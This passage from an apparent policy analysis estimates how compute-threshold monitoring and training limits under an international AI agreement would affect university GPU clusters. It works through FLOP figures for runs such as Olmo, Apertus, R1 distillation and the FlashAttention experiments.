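Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he wants regulators to consider models' actual abilities and the speed of AI-assisted research, as well as the size of individual training runs. The first two are harder to check in a country that is hiding a project.

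### What monitoring would mean for universities

If monitoring started at a few thousand H100 equivalents, it would affect hardly any individual university. It would cover the national academic machines described earlier, such as Horizon, Frontier and Switzerland's Alps, whose professional operators could report large jobs for all their users.

A limit of a few hundred chips would also cover Harvard's Kempner Institute, Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin. They would need to keep a register of chips and probably admit inspectors. Most jobs could pass a simple check, because 10²² FLOP takes at least 2,800 H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic, while a three-day job on eight H100s uses 576. The software would also have to recognise when several short jobs belong to one training run.

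Under the 16-chip limit, a department's cluster of three eight-GPU servers would need monitoring. The training limits would be a bigger problem for large university clusters. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run on 500 H100s passes the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP after 14 hours and the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP after 59 days. A university would need approval for almost any sizeable pretraining run, and a new run like Apertus 70B or Olmo 3.1 32B would be illegal. Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so academics could still do that without approval if the limit counted only the new training.

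Automatic reporting from clusters of several hundred chips seems a tolerable burden if a country joins such an agreement. A ban on algorithm research would be a much greater intrusion. The experiments for FlashAttention took about 440 H100-hours, too few to exceed any of these training limits, so to enforce a ban, officials would have to control what academics study and publish.
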